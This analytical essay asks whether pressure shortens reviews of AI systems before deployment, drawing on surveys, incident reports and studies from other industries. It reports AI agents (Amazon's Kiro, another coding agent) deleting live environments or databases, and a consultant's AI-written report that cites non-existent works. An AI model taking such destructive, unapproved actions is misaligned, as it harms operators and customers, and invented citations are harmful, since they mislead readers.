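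Palmer (2026), in *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs*, reports that 75% of respondents to the Checkmarx survey also said their organisation had knowingly deployed vulnerable code. He attributes this to the pressure, but the respondents gave more varied reasons. Only 27% cited a deadline, while 30% believed that other controls reduced the risk enough and 30% hoped that nobody would discover the flaw. In addition, 27% said they had detected the flaw only after deployment, which would not normally count as deploying it knowingly.

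If Checkmarx asked only the 75% for their reasons, about 20% of organisations had released vulnerable code to meet a deadline. That is still a serious problem, but the share is much smaller than a reader might infer from seeing the 95% and the 75% side by side.

Intelligent CISO reports one comparison from the survey that does involve AI. Among organisations where AI wrote more than 80% of the code, 47% shipped software with known vulnerabilities, compared with 14% where AI wrote no more than 20%. Both figures are well below 75%, so they probably come from a different question or a stricter count. Organisations that let AI write most of their code may also be younger or have smaller security teams, which could explain part of the gap.

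### Surveys in which companies slow down

Other survey results are more reassuring. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the share of organisations that had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them once. About a third still had no such process.

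A survey by Aikido Security, another software security company, suggests that many companies act on what they find. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects over safety and security* reports that 76% had to "stop, restrict, or roll back" AI projects over the past year. This covers much more than halting. It would include an insurer that kept its assistant but barred it from translated claims, as well as one whose review before release had failed and who withdrew the assistant after it had sent customers faulty letters.

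Among companies that released software several times a day, the figure was 98%. These companies may be more careful or have worse faults, but they may also just have more projects. If each project had a 5% chance of being stopped, restricted or rolled back, a company with 28 projects would have a 76% chance of at least one such case, and a company with 76 projects would have a 98% chance.

Apono, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, found that 98% of security professionals said security and data concerns had already slowed AI agent projects, reduced their scope or added review steps (CIO Influence). The survey was conducted in December 2025 and covered 250 senior people at organisations with at least 250 employees, according to *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026). *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles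 to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported two more surveys that seem to point in opposite directions. In one by IBM, 77% of technology executives said AI adoption was outpacing governance. In one by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project.

### How both sets of surveys can be right

One company can truthfully give all of these answers. Suppose the insurer's security team has cut its test from 40 hours to 22 to keep up with an AI mandate. The team still finds that the assistant can open other customers' files, so the insurer restricts it for three weeks while the vendor fixes the problem. The chief executive complains about the delay. In a survey, the chief risk officer would report a review process, pressure to approve, a restricted project and a governance delay, but no question would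 cover the 18 hours cut from the test.

The World Economic Forum's figures for the share of companies that test their AI systems could rise even while total testing time falls. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that each deploy one system a year, 37 might test for 40 hours each in 2025 and 64 for 22 hours each in 2026. Total testing time would then fall from 1,480 hours to 1,408. Nobody has published the real hours, so total testing time may instead have risen.

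Three quarters of Aikido's respondents made significant changes to their live software at least weekly, but only two in ten checked its security that often. If these percentages share the same base, at least 55% changed their software more often than they checked its security, and at least 31% did that and also stopped, restricted or rolled back an AI project.

The surveys also set a low bar for a yes. The events in this table are invented, and each would be enough.

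| Survey | Figure | A mild event that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | 67% felt pressured | A colleague urges approval, and the manager refuses |
| EY, September | 47% know of a bypass | One of 50 projects launches before a form is signed |
| World Economic Forum | 64% have a process | Staff fill in a one-page checklist |
| ITPro, on Aikido | 76% stopped, restricted or rolled back | Staff lose access to one chatbot function |
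| EconoTimes, on OneTrust | 96% slowed or complicated | A review adds one meeting |

If companies took on more AI projects, most of these percentages would rise even if each project were treated as before, because a company with more projects is more likely to have at least one bypass or halt. A survey that asked companies about their last ten projects would avoid this problem.

Survey figures are much lower when the questions cover how thorough a company's AI controls are. The professional association ISACA found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy in 2026, up from 28% a year earlier. But only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system after a security incident. These questions concern systems already in use,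 but the answers show that an organisation can have a policy well before it is able to carry it out.

### Sponsors who sell the remedy

Most of these sponsors sell something that would help with the problem they found. Trend Micro's press release ends by describing the company's AI security platform. EY offers a service for AI accountability and controls on its *Know Your AI* page. OneTrust sells software for managing governance, so it benefits if companies find governance slow.

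This interest doesn't explain why the surveys seem to disagree, because the same kind of sponsor can profit from either result. A security vendor benefits from a survey showing that managers feel pressed to approve unsafe AI, and also from one showing that they hold projects back until better controls are in place. Apono's co-founder, Ofir Stein, told CIO Influence that it was unrealistic to expect CISOs to approve broad autonomy for agents without mature identity and access controls, which Apono sells. He may well be right, but a survey that found companies were checking AI adequately with their existing tools would have been less useful to Apono.

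A survey's sponsor can shape the result by choosing which answer to put in the headline. For example, Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% of the 950 leaders surveyed by Grant Thornton lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That 78% includes anyone who was only fairly confident. Tom Puthiyamadam, the firm's head of advisory services, told Axios in *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) that the "urgency to deploy has outpaced the urgency to create guardrails". The survey may support that claim, but the 78% figure is weak evidence for it.

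A survey's sponsor can also set the standard that companies fail to meet. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. EY defined an "agentic chain of control" as the ability to monitor most or all AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 6% had this ability, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. A company that monitored all of its high-risk agents but not a few hundred harmless ones could fall outside the 6%.

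Differences in samples and definitions can produce larger gaps between surveys than any real change. EY found a formal AI governance policy at 98% of large US public companies, while Trend Micro found comprehensive AI policies at 38% of organisations in 23 countries. The companies differ in size and location, and a formal policy is an easier standard to meet than a comprehensive one. A writer could cite one 2026 survey as evidence that AI governance is nearly universal and another as evidence that most companies lack it.

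Comparisons between years have the same weakness. Checkmarx's *AI-Coding Becomes a Risky Norm as Use of AI-Coding Assistants Takes Off* reported that more than 80% of organisations in its 2025 survey shipped vulnerable code. The share fell to 75% in 2026, while AI was writing more of the code. This may not be a real improvement, because the sample grew from about 1,500 people to 2,350 and may have included a different mix of countries and jobs. The World Economic Forum's increase of 27 points is harder to attribute to a change in the sample, and ISACA's figures moved in the same direction. Companies are probably adding review processes, even if the true growth is smaller than reported.

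### What 161 academic studies found

Academic research avoids some of these problems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, that involved people who work on AI in companies. *Responsible AI* here means work on matters such as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency, so it covers much, though not all, of a pre-deployment review.

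More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Practitioners described having to fit their checks into schedules and budgets set by product teams. In two recent studies, they ran only surface-level tests for bias because they lacked time to look deeper. Staff who argued for responsible AI work often met resistance from leaders if it would cost money or delay a launch. Some feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

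These accounts closely match the queue and the hollow paperwork that pressure might produce at an insurer. Many research teams, mostly academics with no product to sell, gathered them over six years, so they are better evidence than the vendor surveys for the claim that reviewers lose out to deadlines, at least at companies that build AI.

They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The 120 is a count of papers, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of companies neglect the work. Many participants were responsible AI specialists, and specialists in almost any field would like more staff and time. Several studies may also have drawn on the same few technology companies. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but might share its assumptions.

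The studies' methods can't establish what causes shallow reviews. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. A reviewer who had two days and missed a fault may sincerely blame the deadline, but an interview can't show whether they would have found it in four days.

The larger problem for deployers is that few studies covered the legal, compliance and purchasing staff who would run much of the insurer's review. Deng and colleagues found that research has concentrated instead on machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user-experience researchers. A purchasing officer may face less pressure than an engineer with a launch date, or may have even less power to resist it. Most studies also dealt with predictive models, not generative AI, and only nine included participants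 from Asia.

The studies also show improvement. Before 2022, participants often said they did no fairness testing or improvised it. From 2023 onward, more of them described regular tests, dedicated jobs and internal audits. This fits the World Economic Forum's finding that more companies have a review process.

But Deng and colleagues warn that a company can adopt review procedures to satisfy a regulator without changing what it does, which they call "symbolic compliance". They cite Lauren Edelman's research on American personnel departments, which added formal procedures in response to anti-discrimination law while actual practices could stay much the same. An increase in committees and checklists therefore doesn't show whether reviews have improved or become more of a formality.

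### What a better study would measure

Researchers could learn much more from even an ordinary survey by asking about events that respondents can look up. EY could have asked its 202 decision-makers how many of their last ten AI releases had completed every required check before launch. The answers would cover about 2,000 releases and distinguish a company with one lapse from a company with ten. EY could also have asked for the start and end dates of the latest review. People might still slant their answers, but they would find it harder to exaggerate dates than feelings.

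Better still, researchers could work from companies' records, as He and colleagues did with code reviews. For each AI system, they would need the date a department requested a review, the hours reviewers spent and the number of cases they tested. They would compare these with what the company's rule required at the time, and record what the company did about each serious finding.

The records would leave out systems that nobody submitted, so researchers would also have to search a random sample of departments for unlisted AI tools. This should give a more reliable figure than an executive's guess that 52% of projects lack approval.

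To find out whether pressure causes the change, researchers would have to follow the same companies for perhaps two years and note when each AI mandate or efficiency target took effect. If departments received their targets at different times, those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Gong and colleagues used such staggered timing to study a usage target at one company. Without a comparison group, shorter reviews after a mandate could mean reviewers had become more skilled or had bought better tools.

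Finally, the study would need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on complaints. An outside team could test a random sample of released systems, including some that had skipped review, without knowing how long the original checks had taken. Researchers could also plant harmless faults in test copies and give some reviewers 40 hours and others 22. If the longer review caught 80% of the faults and the shorter one 60%, about 80 planted faults in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would need more faults if each system contained several, because a reviewer who misses one may miss the rest for the same reason.

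## What have AI failures at deploying companies shown?

Until somebody runs such a study, most of what outsiders know about particular reviews comes from failures that became public. For each failure, it helps to ask whether the company reviewed the AI system before using it, whether it skipped or shortened any checks and, if so, whether pressure was the reason, and whether a full review would have caught the fault.

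News reports tend to cover the first two questions and leave readers to assume the rest. But a hasty review does no extra harm if a careful one would have missed the same fault, and companies also skip checks when they are under no pressure to hurry.

### Amazon's December outage

Amazon's failures have the most detailed public record, though the company disputes much of it. Amazon develops and sells a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. Kiro can change software itself as well as suggest changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* specifies that the goal was for 80% of developers to use AI for coding tasks at least once a week.

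In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let the tool, Kiro, make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup that the system runs in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

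According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role, meaning the engineer's account had the wrong permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

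In both versions of events, an engineer's user account had overly broad permissions. Amazon denies that the AI was the cause and told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But part of a pre-deployment review is finding out what a new tool could delete, so for the review it hardly matters whether the fault counts as human or AI error.

Whether a full review would have caught the problem depends on whose version of events is right. If every agent at AWS inherited its engineer's permissions and could skip the second approval, a reviewer could have found the gap by having Kiro try to delete something while using an ordinary engineer's account. If only one role was misconfigured, Kiro would have passed that test, and someone would have had to check the permissions of each role. Amazon's remedy covered production access in general, which fits the first version slightly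 better, though companies often fix more than the part that broke.

The dispute over a second outage was mostly about where it happened. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The Decoder reports that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Little else about it is public, so it doesn't help much in answering the four questions.

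The 80% goal is weak evidence that pressure caused the December outage. A developer could meet it by asking Kiro one question a week, and the reported goal did not require anyone to let an agent change a live system unattended. Because the goal was tracked, developers may still have felt they were expected to use Kiro more heavily.

Convenience could explain the engineers' choice just as well. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let an AI agent update a website, and it deleted the live database, which held years of course data. He later restored the database, and wrote that by letting the agent both make and execute the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Nolan mentions no employer or usage target in Grigorev's case.

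### The retail outages in March

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week in early March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reported losses of about 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

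Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, asked staff to attend a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

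The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or that somebody checked the draft and found it wrong. The published quotations fit either explanation.

Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the real cause was that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have.

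The draft and the rebuttal could both be accurate on this point, because an engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice has arguably made an "AI-assisted change" without using any AI-written code. The draft also described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon was counting outages from a single week. Amazon did not identify which outage involved the AI tool, so that incident could account for a small part of the total lost orders or most of them.

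Four incidents, only one of which involved AI, are too few to show whether AI made outages more likely. Suppose a quarter of all changes to the site involved AI tools. If AI made no difference, about one outage in four would involve it. If AI tripled the risk of a change, half of all outages would involve it, but there would still be a 31% chance that no more than one of four outages did. Amazon says it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To test that, it would need to compare failure rates for changes made with and without AI over many months.

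A review of the AI tool might well have caught its reliance on an old wiki page if the testers had asked questions whose answers had recently changed. The insurer could test its claims assistant the same way, by asking about a policy clause it rewrote last month. But such a test would show only that the tool sometimes relies on old pages, and it would not have repaired the systems that let one mistake spread.

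The two sides also disagree about what Amazon changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "code safety reset" on roughly 335 critical retail systems, with extra approvals and documentation. Amazon's statement and this account can both be true if the extra approvals applied to every change on those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

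### Job cuts and pressure to use AI

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Roytburg. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written in June 2025 that the company would need fewer employees because of efficiency gains from AI, but he later attributed the October cuts to culture.

Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to deal with more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the rise in outages. If the engineers are right, an efficiency target could have weakened Amazon's checks by leaving fewer people to read changes and repair faults, even though nobody ordered a faster release.

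Both outages came soon after large job cuts, but Amazon was also rolling out new AI tools in those months, so the timing does not show whether the cuts caused them. AWS also had a more serious outage of 15 hours in October 2025, which the company blamed on a bug in its automation software. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that further cuts in October 2026 hit retail engineering teams, and *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reports about 300 more in the stores team in December. With daily incident counts for each team, researchers could check whether teams that lost more people then had more incidents.

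There is better evidence that staff felt pressured to use AI. In The Guardian's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, more than half a dozen current and former Amazon employees described this pressure and said the company was tracking their use. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some employees automated unnecessary tasks to show managers more activity. Amazon's engineering leaders partly conceded the problem in a memo that Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and complexity, but added that the measures correlate well with the results that matter.

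The evidence on whether this pressure weakened code review is mixed. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Before the outages, TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reported that nearly 80% of AI-generated code reviews shipped without further changes. This could mean that the code was good or that engineers approved it too easily.

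But a retail engineer called Denny described a review that worked. A colleague had reported that an AI agent saved almost a week on a new feature, according to People Matters. Other engineers then left dozens of comments about errors in the code, and fixing those errors took up the time saved. Denny blamed the pressure to use AI for "worse quality code and more work for everyone".

Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. The employees who spoke to reporters were mostly anonymous, and some feared for their jobs. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has good reason to deny that Kiro caused an outage. Amazon has not released its internal postmortem on the December outage, which might show who approved the agent's permissions and whether anyone had asked for more time.

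### Rite Aid's untested cameras

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system compared camera images of each visitor with a database of suspects and alerted staff to matches. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the company to court in December 2023, alleging that staff had detained people, searched them or called the police after incorrect alerts.

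The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before or after putting it to use. According to the FTC, the company also never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system, even though the vendor had expressly refused to vouch for its accuracy or take responsibility for false matches. That refusal gave Rite Aid a clear reason to do its own testing.

Some of the errors were easy to spot. The FTC said the system had flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country and matched customers with people enrolled thousands of miles away. False matches were also more likely at stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White areas.

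Deadline pressure seems unlikely to explain Rite Aid's failure. According to a summary by the US National Criminal Justice Association, the complaint covers October 2012 to July 2020. A company in a hurry might skip a four-week test at launch, but Rite Aid had almost eight years to run one. Cost, indifference or misplaced trust in the technology could each explain the failure.

Rite Aid pressed security staff to add people to the database, training them to "push for as many enrollments as possible". This probably made errors more common, because each person added is another chance for a false match. Suppose a store compares each of its 1,000 daily visitors with 1,000 enrolled people, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The store would get about seven false alerts a week. If one enrolled person visits each week and the camera always recognises them, seven of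 every eight alerts would be wrong. Doubling the database would double the false alerts.

Rite Aid could have found an error rate like this by running the cameras in one store for two weeks and having staff check each match by eye, without acting on the alerts.

The case ended in a settlement that barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, so no court tested the allegations. The company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Progressive Grocer. Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) quotes a company statement that it had stopped using the system before the FTC began investigating. But the FTC counted hundreds of stores. If its number and dates are right, the program was larger and lasted longer than the word "pilot" suggests.

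### A voice bot, a hiring chatbot and a consultant's report

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the closest example of a company under pressure to meet an efficiency target. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

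Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls per person per working day. If an agent took 40 calls a day, the bot would have replaced about ten people. The jobs may have included other work, and the bank may have expected the bot to improve. But the bank could probably have seen from a few weeks of call counts and overtime records that 45 was too many.

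The bot may have worked as designed, and the bank may have tested it well, but the bank misjudged how much work the bot would save. Pressure to cut costs is a plausible reason for that mistake, but the bank did not say whether it set a savings target before it had results from the bot.

At McDonald's, the fault was in the vendor's security. McDonald's screened job applicants with a chatbot called Olivia, supplied by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old Paradox.ai test account whose password was "123456". By changing a number in a request, they could open other applicants' records, including names, phone numbers and chats. They estimated that up to 64 million records were exposed.

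Paradox.ai fixed the fault within about a day. It said that nobody had used the account since 2019, that it should have closed it, and that the researchers had viewed only a handful of records. The language model played no part in the fault. An ordinary security test includes trying common passwords and altering record numbers, so a full test would very probably have caught it. McDonald's would have needed Paradox.ai's permission to run one. Nobody has produced evidence that haste caused the fault, and a forgotten test account looks more like careless account management.

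Deloitte Australia failed to check what its AI had written. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review a system that penalises welfare recipients, and published the firm's report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee.

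Checking references is dull but doesn't take long. At five minutes each, one person can check a report's 140 references in less than 12 hours. A consulting firm with a deadline and a fixed fee has a reason to skip this, but Deloitte never publicly gave that reason. Its staff may have been rushed or have trusted the citations because they looked right.

### Answers to the four questions

The table sets out the answers for each case. "Unknown" means that the public record does not settle the question.

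| Case | Was there a review? | Was it skipped or shortened? | Was pressure the reason? | Would a full review have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025 | Unknown for Kiro; no second approval for the change | Reportedly skipped; Amazon blames a misconfigured role | Possibly; no direct evidence | Probably, if all agents had such access; otherwise uncertain |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Engineers blame job cuts for more incidents; Amazon disputes it | Perhaps the outdated advice, but not its wide effect |
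| Rite Aid | No accuracy test, according to the FTC | Skipped | No sign of a deadline | Very probably |
| Commonwealth Bank | Of the job cuts, yes; of the bot, unknown | Incomplete, as the bank admitted | Plausible, but unproven | Probably |
| McDonald's and Paradox.ai | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence | Very probably |
| Deloitte Australia | Unknown | Nobody caught the false references | No evidence | Yes, for the references |

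The answers about pressure are the weakest. The last column is fairly encouraging for reviewers, because in most of these cases an ordinary check lasting between a few hours and a few weeks would probably have found the fault. None of the cases required the most advanced testing.

### Why incidents rarely prove that pressure was to blame

Public accounts seldom include an internal timeline. To show that pressure shortened Amazon's checks, an investigator would need to know how long the company planned to spend reviewing Kiro, how long it actually spent, and who asked for the change. Reporters knew of a usage goal and of an outage five months after the tool's launch. Those facts are a reason to suspect pressure, but an investigator would still have to connect the goal to the outage.

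Hindsight also makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. Before an agent deleted an environment, deletion was one of many possible failures, and a reviewer with 40 hours might reasonably have tested for others. The AWS employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable" said so after they had happened, and a warning written before launch would be much stronger evidence.

The most serious gap is that nobody counts the rushed releases that went well. Suppose companies make 1,000 AI releases, rush 900 of them, and 2% fail whether or not they were rushed. Then 18 of the 20 failures will have followed a rushed review, although rushing made no difference. Now suppose companies rush only 500 of the 1,000, and 15 of the 20 failures come from those. Rushed releases then fail 3% of the time and the others 1%, so rushing has tripled the risk, even though rushed releases make up a smaller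 share of the failures than in the first case.

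## What happened to checks in other industries when time ran short?

Some organisations outside AI have records of the rushed decisions that went well. Patent offices, hospitals and car inspection stations record thousands or millions of decisions, and some of their records also show how much pressure people were under at the time.

### Half the hours for each patent

The best evidence on reviewers who get less time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. An examiner there reads an application, searches for earlier inventions like it and decides whether to grant a patent. The office allots hours to each application based on the field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10% to 15%.

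Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, so the result could not come from some examiners being stricter than others. The last column of the table shows how the share of applications that examiners granted changed from their own rate at the lowest grade.

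| Pay grade | Hours, simple tools | Hours, AI inventions | Change in grant rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 |

Part of the increase could come from the experience examiners gain as they move up in grade. When the researchers estimated the effects of experience and grade separately, the increase from lowest to highest grade shrank to 10.3 percentage points. That is still large for an office that granted 68% of applications overall.

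Promotion changes other things too. Examiners earn more, but they also get raises within a grade, and their grant rate does not keep rising with those raises. They do not seem to receive easier applications, since supervisors assign most applications at random. The most serious alternative explanation is that examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague at the last two steps in the table, which might make them careless. However, the grant rate also rose at the four earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same, although supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight.

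The examiners seem to have saved time on the slowest part of the job, rejecting inventions as obvious, which usually requires piecing together several earlier documents. The share of rejections that relied on obviousness fell by about five percentage points between the lowest examiner grade and the highest.

The extra patents were weaker than average. Frakes and Wasserman compared US grants with decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. When owners of US patents had also applied to both offices, both granted the patent in 44% of cases on average. That share was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. The researchers could not establish how many of the extra patents were legally invalid.

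An insurer that shortens its security test from 40 hours to 22 makes about the same cut as the patent office makes in examiners' time between its lowest and highest grades. The work is also similar, since testers and examiners both look for a reason to say no and may find it only in the last few hours.

US law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless the examiner can state a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time to search grants the patent. The patent result therefore applies most directly to companies where the reviewer has to prove that a system is dangerous. Under the insurer's original rule, running out of time to finish a test should lead to a delay.

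### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to review new drugs, and in return the agency has aimed to decide by set deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered in the last weeks before these deadlines (*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, 2008). In the figures they first published, drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times.

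The FDA disputed the data in a letter to the same journal, and the researchers published corrected figures, so 5.5 is not their final estimate. It was also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8, because companies withdraw few drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and severe safety warnings.

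Even with perfect data, the comparison would have a weakness that the patent study largely avoids. Obviously good drugs get through early, so those that reviewers are still discussing in the last month may have been doubtful from the start. They would then cause more problems later even if the deadline made no one careless.

An insurer that promises a two-week turnaround could look for the same pattern in its own files. If many approvals are dated on the last day or two, its analysts could retest a sample of those systems and a sample of those approved earlier. They would have to compare systems in the same risk tier to avoid the same problem as the drug researchers. Retesting matters more for the insurer than for the FDA, because doctors and patients report side effects to the FDA for years after an approval.

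### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Financial targets can weaken safety work even when nobody shortens a review. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied workplace injuries at US companies that exactly met analysts' forecasts of earnings per share or beat them by no more than two cents. A company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast by a cent, so these companies had probably worked hard to meet it.

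A study of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011 used separate injury records for each factory, shop or warehouse. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, a typical site had about 42 injuries a year per 1,000 employees if its company only just met its earnings forecast, against 37 at other companies. After allowing for other differences, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher. The researchers' own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts the difference at roughly 12%.

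Along with the extra injuries, these companies had higher output per employee, which suggests faster work or longer hours, and their managers cut spending that was easy to postpone. That spending includes training and safety oversight, but company accounts don't list them separately, so the researchers could not confirm that managers had cut them.

The study can't establish that the forecasts caused the injuries. Caskey and Ozel assumed that companies landing exactly on a forecast had been under pressure, but those companies may also differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison group also included companies that had tried just as hard to meet a forecast and narrowly missed. If their employees also got hurt more often, the true effect of pressure is larger than the estimate.

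The situation in this study is the closest to an efficiency target. If a chief executive promises investors $10 million of savings from AI, staff can see that the security test stands in the way, even if the executive never mentions it. But the size of the effect does not carry over to AI. A tired warehouse worker gets hurt the same day, while a poorly tested assistant might work well for months, so managers would have even less reason to notice what they had given up.

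The effect was weaker where managers had more to lose from injuries. It was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where employers pay more for injury insurance, and among companies that depended on government contracts, since governments may turn away bidders with poor safety records. This fits the calculation for the two rival insurers, who stop rushing once they bear enough of the harm themselves.

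Attention from investors can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* links more analyst coverage to fewer injuries, especially at companies with weak internal controls. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts followed the company. Analysts whose forecasts put pressure on a company may therefore also notice when that pressure becomes dangerous. Analysts who follow insurers could ask how many AI releases skipped a test, but insurers would first have to publish that number.

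### Inspectors who need their customers

A reviewer may have a reason to approve even when there is plenty of time. In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions at a price fixed by the state, and most of them also sell repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests from 11,423 stations. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, so a strict station risked losing years of repair work.

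Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a station raised its pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in a hundred of those would have passed if the station had had one more competitor nearby.

Stations with many nearby competitors could have higher pass rates because they test cars in better condition or have better mechanics, so the researchers looked for cases where competition should not matter. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby competitors. Each competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but the effect was close to zero for newer cars, which faced a stricter rule. These comparisons make leniency a much more likely explanation than better cars,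 although nobody directly observed mechanics cheating.

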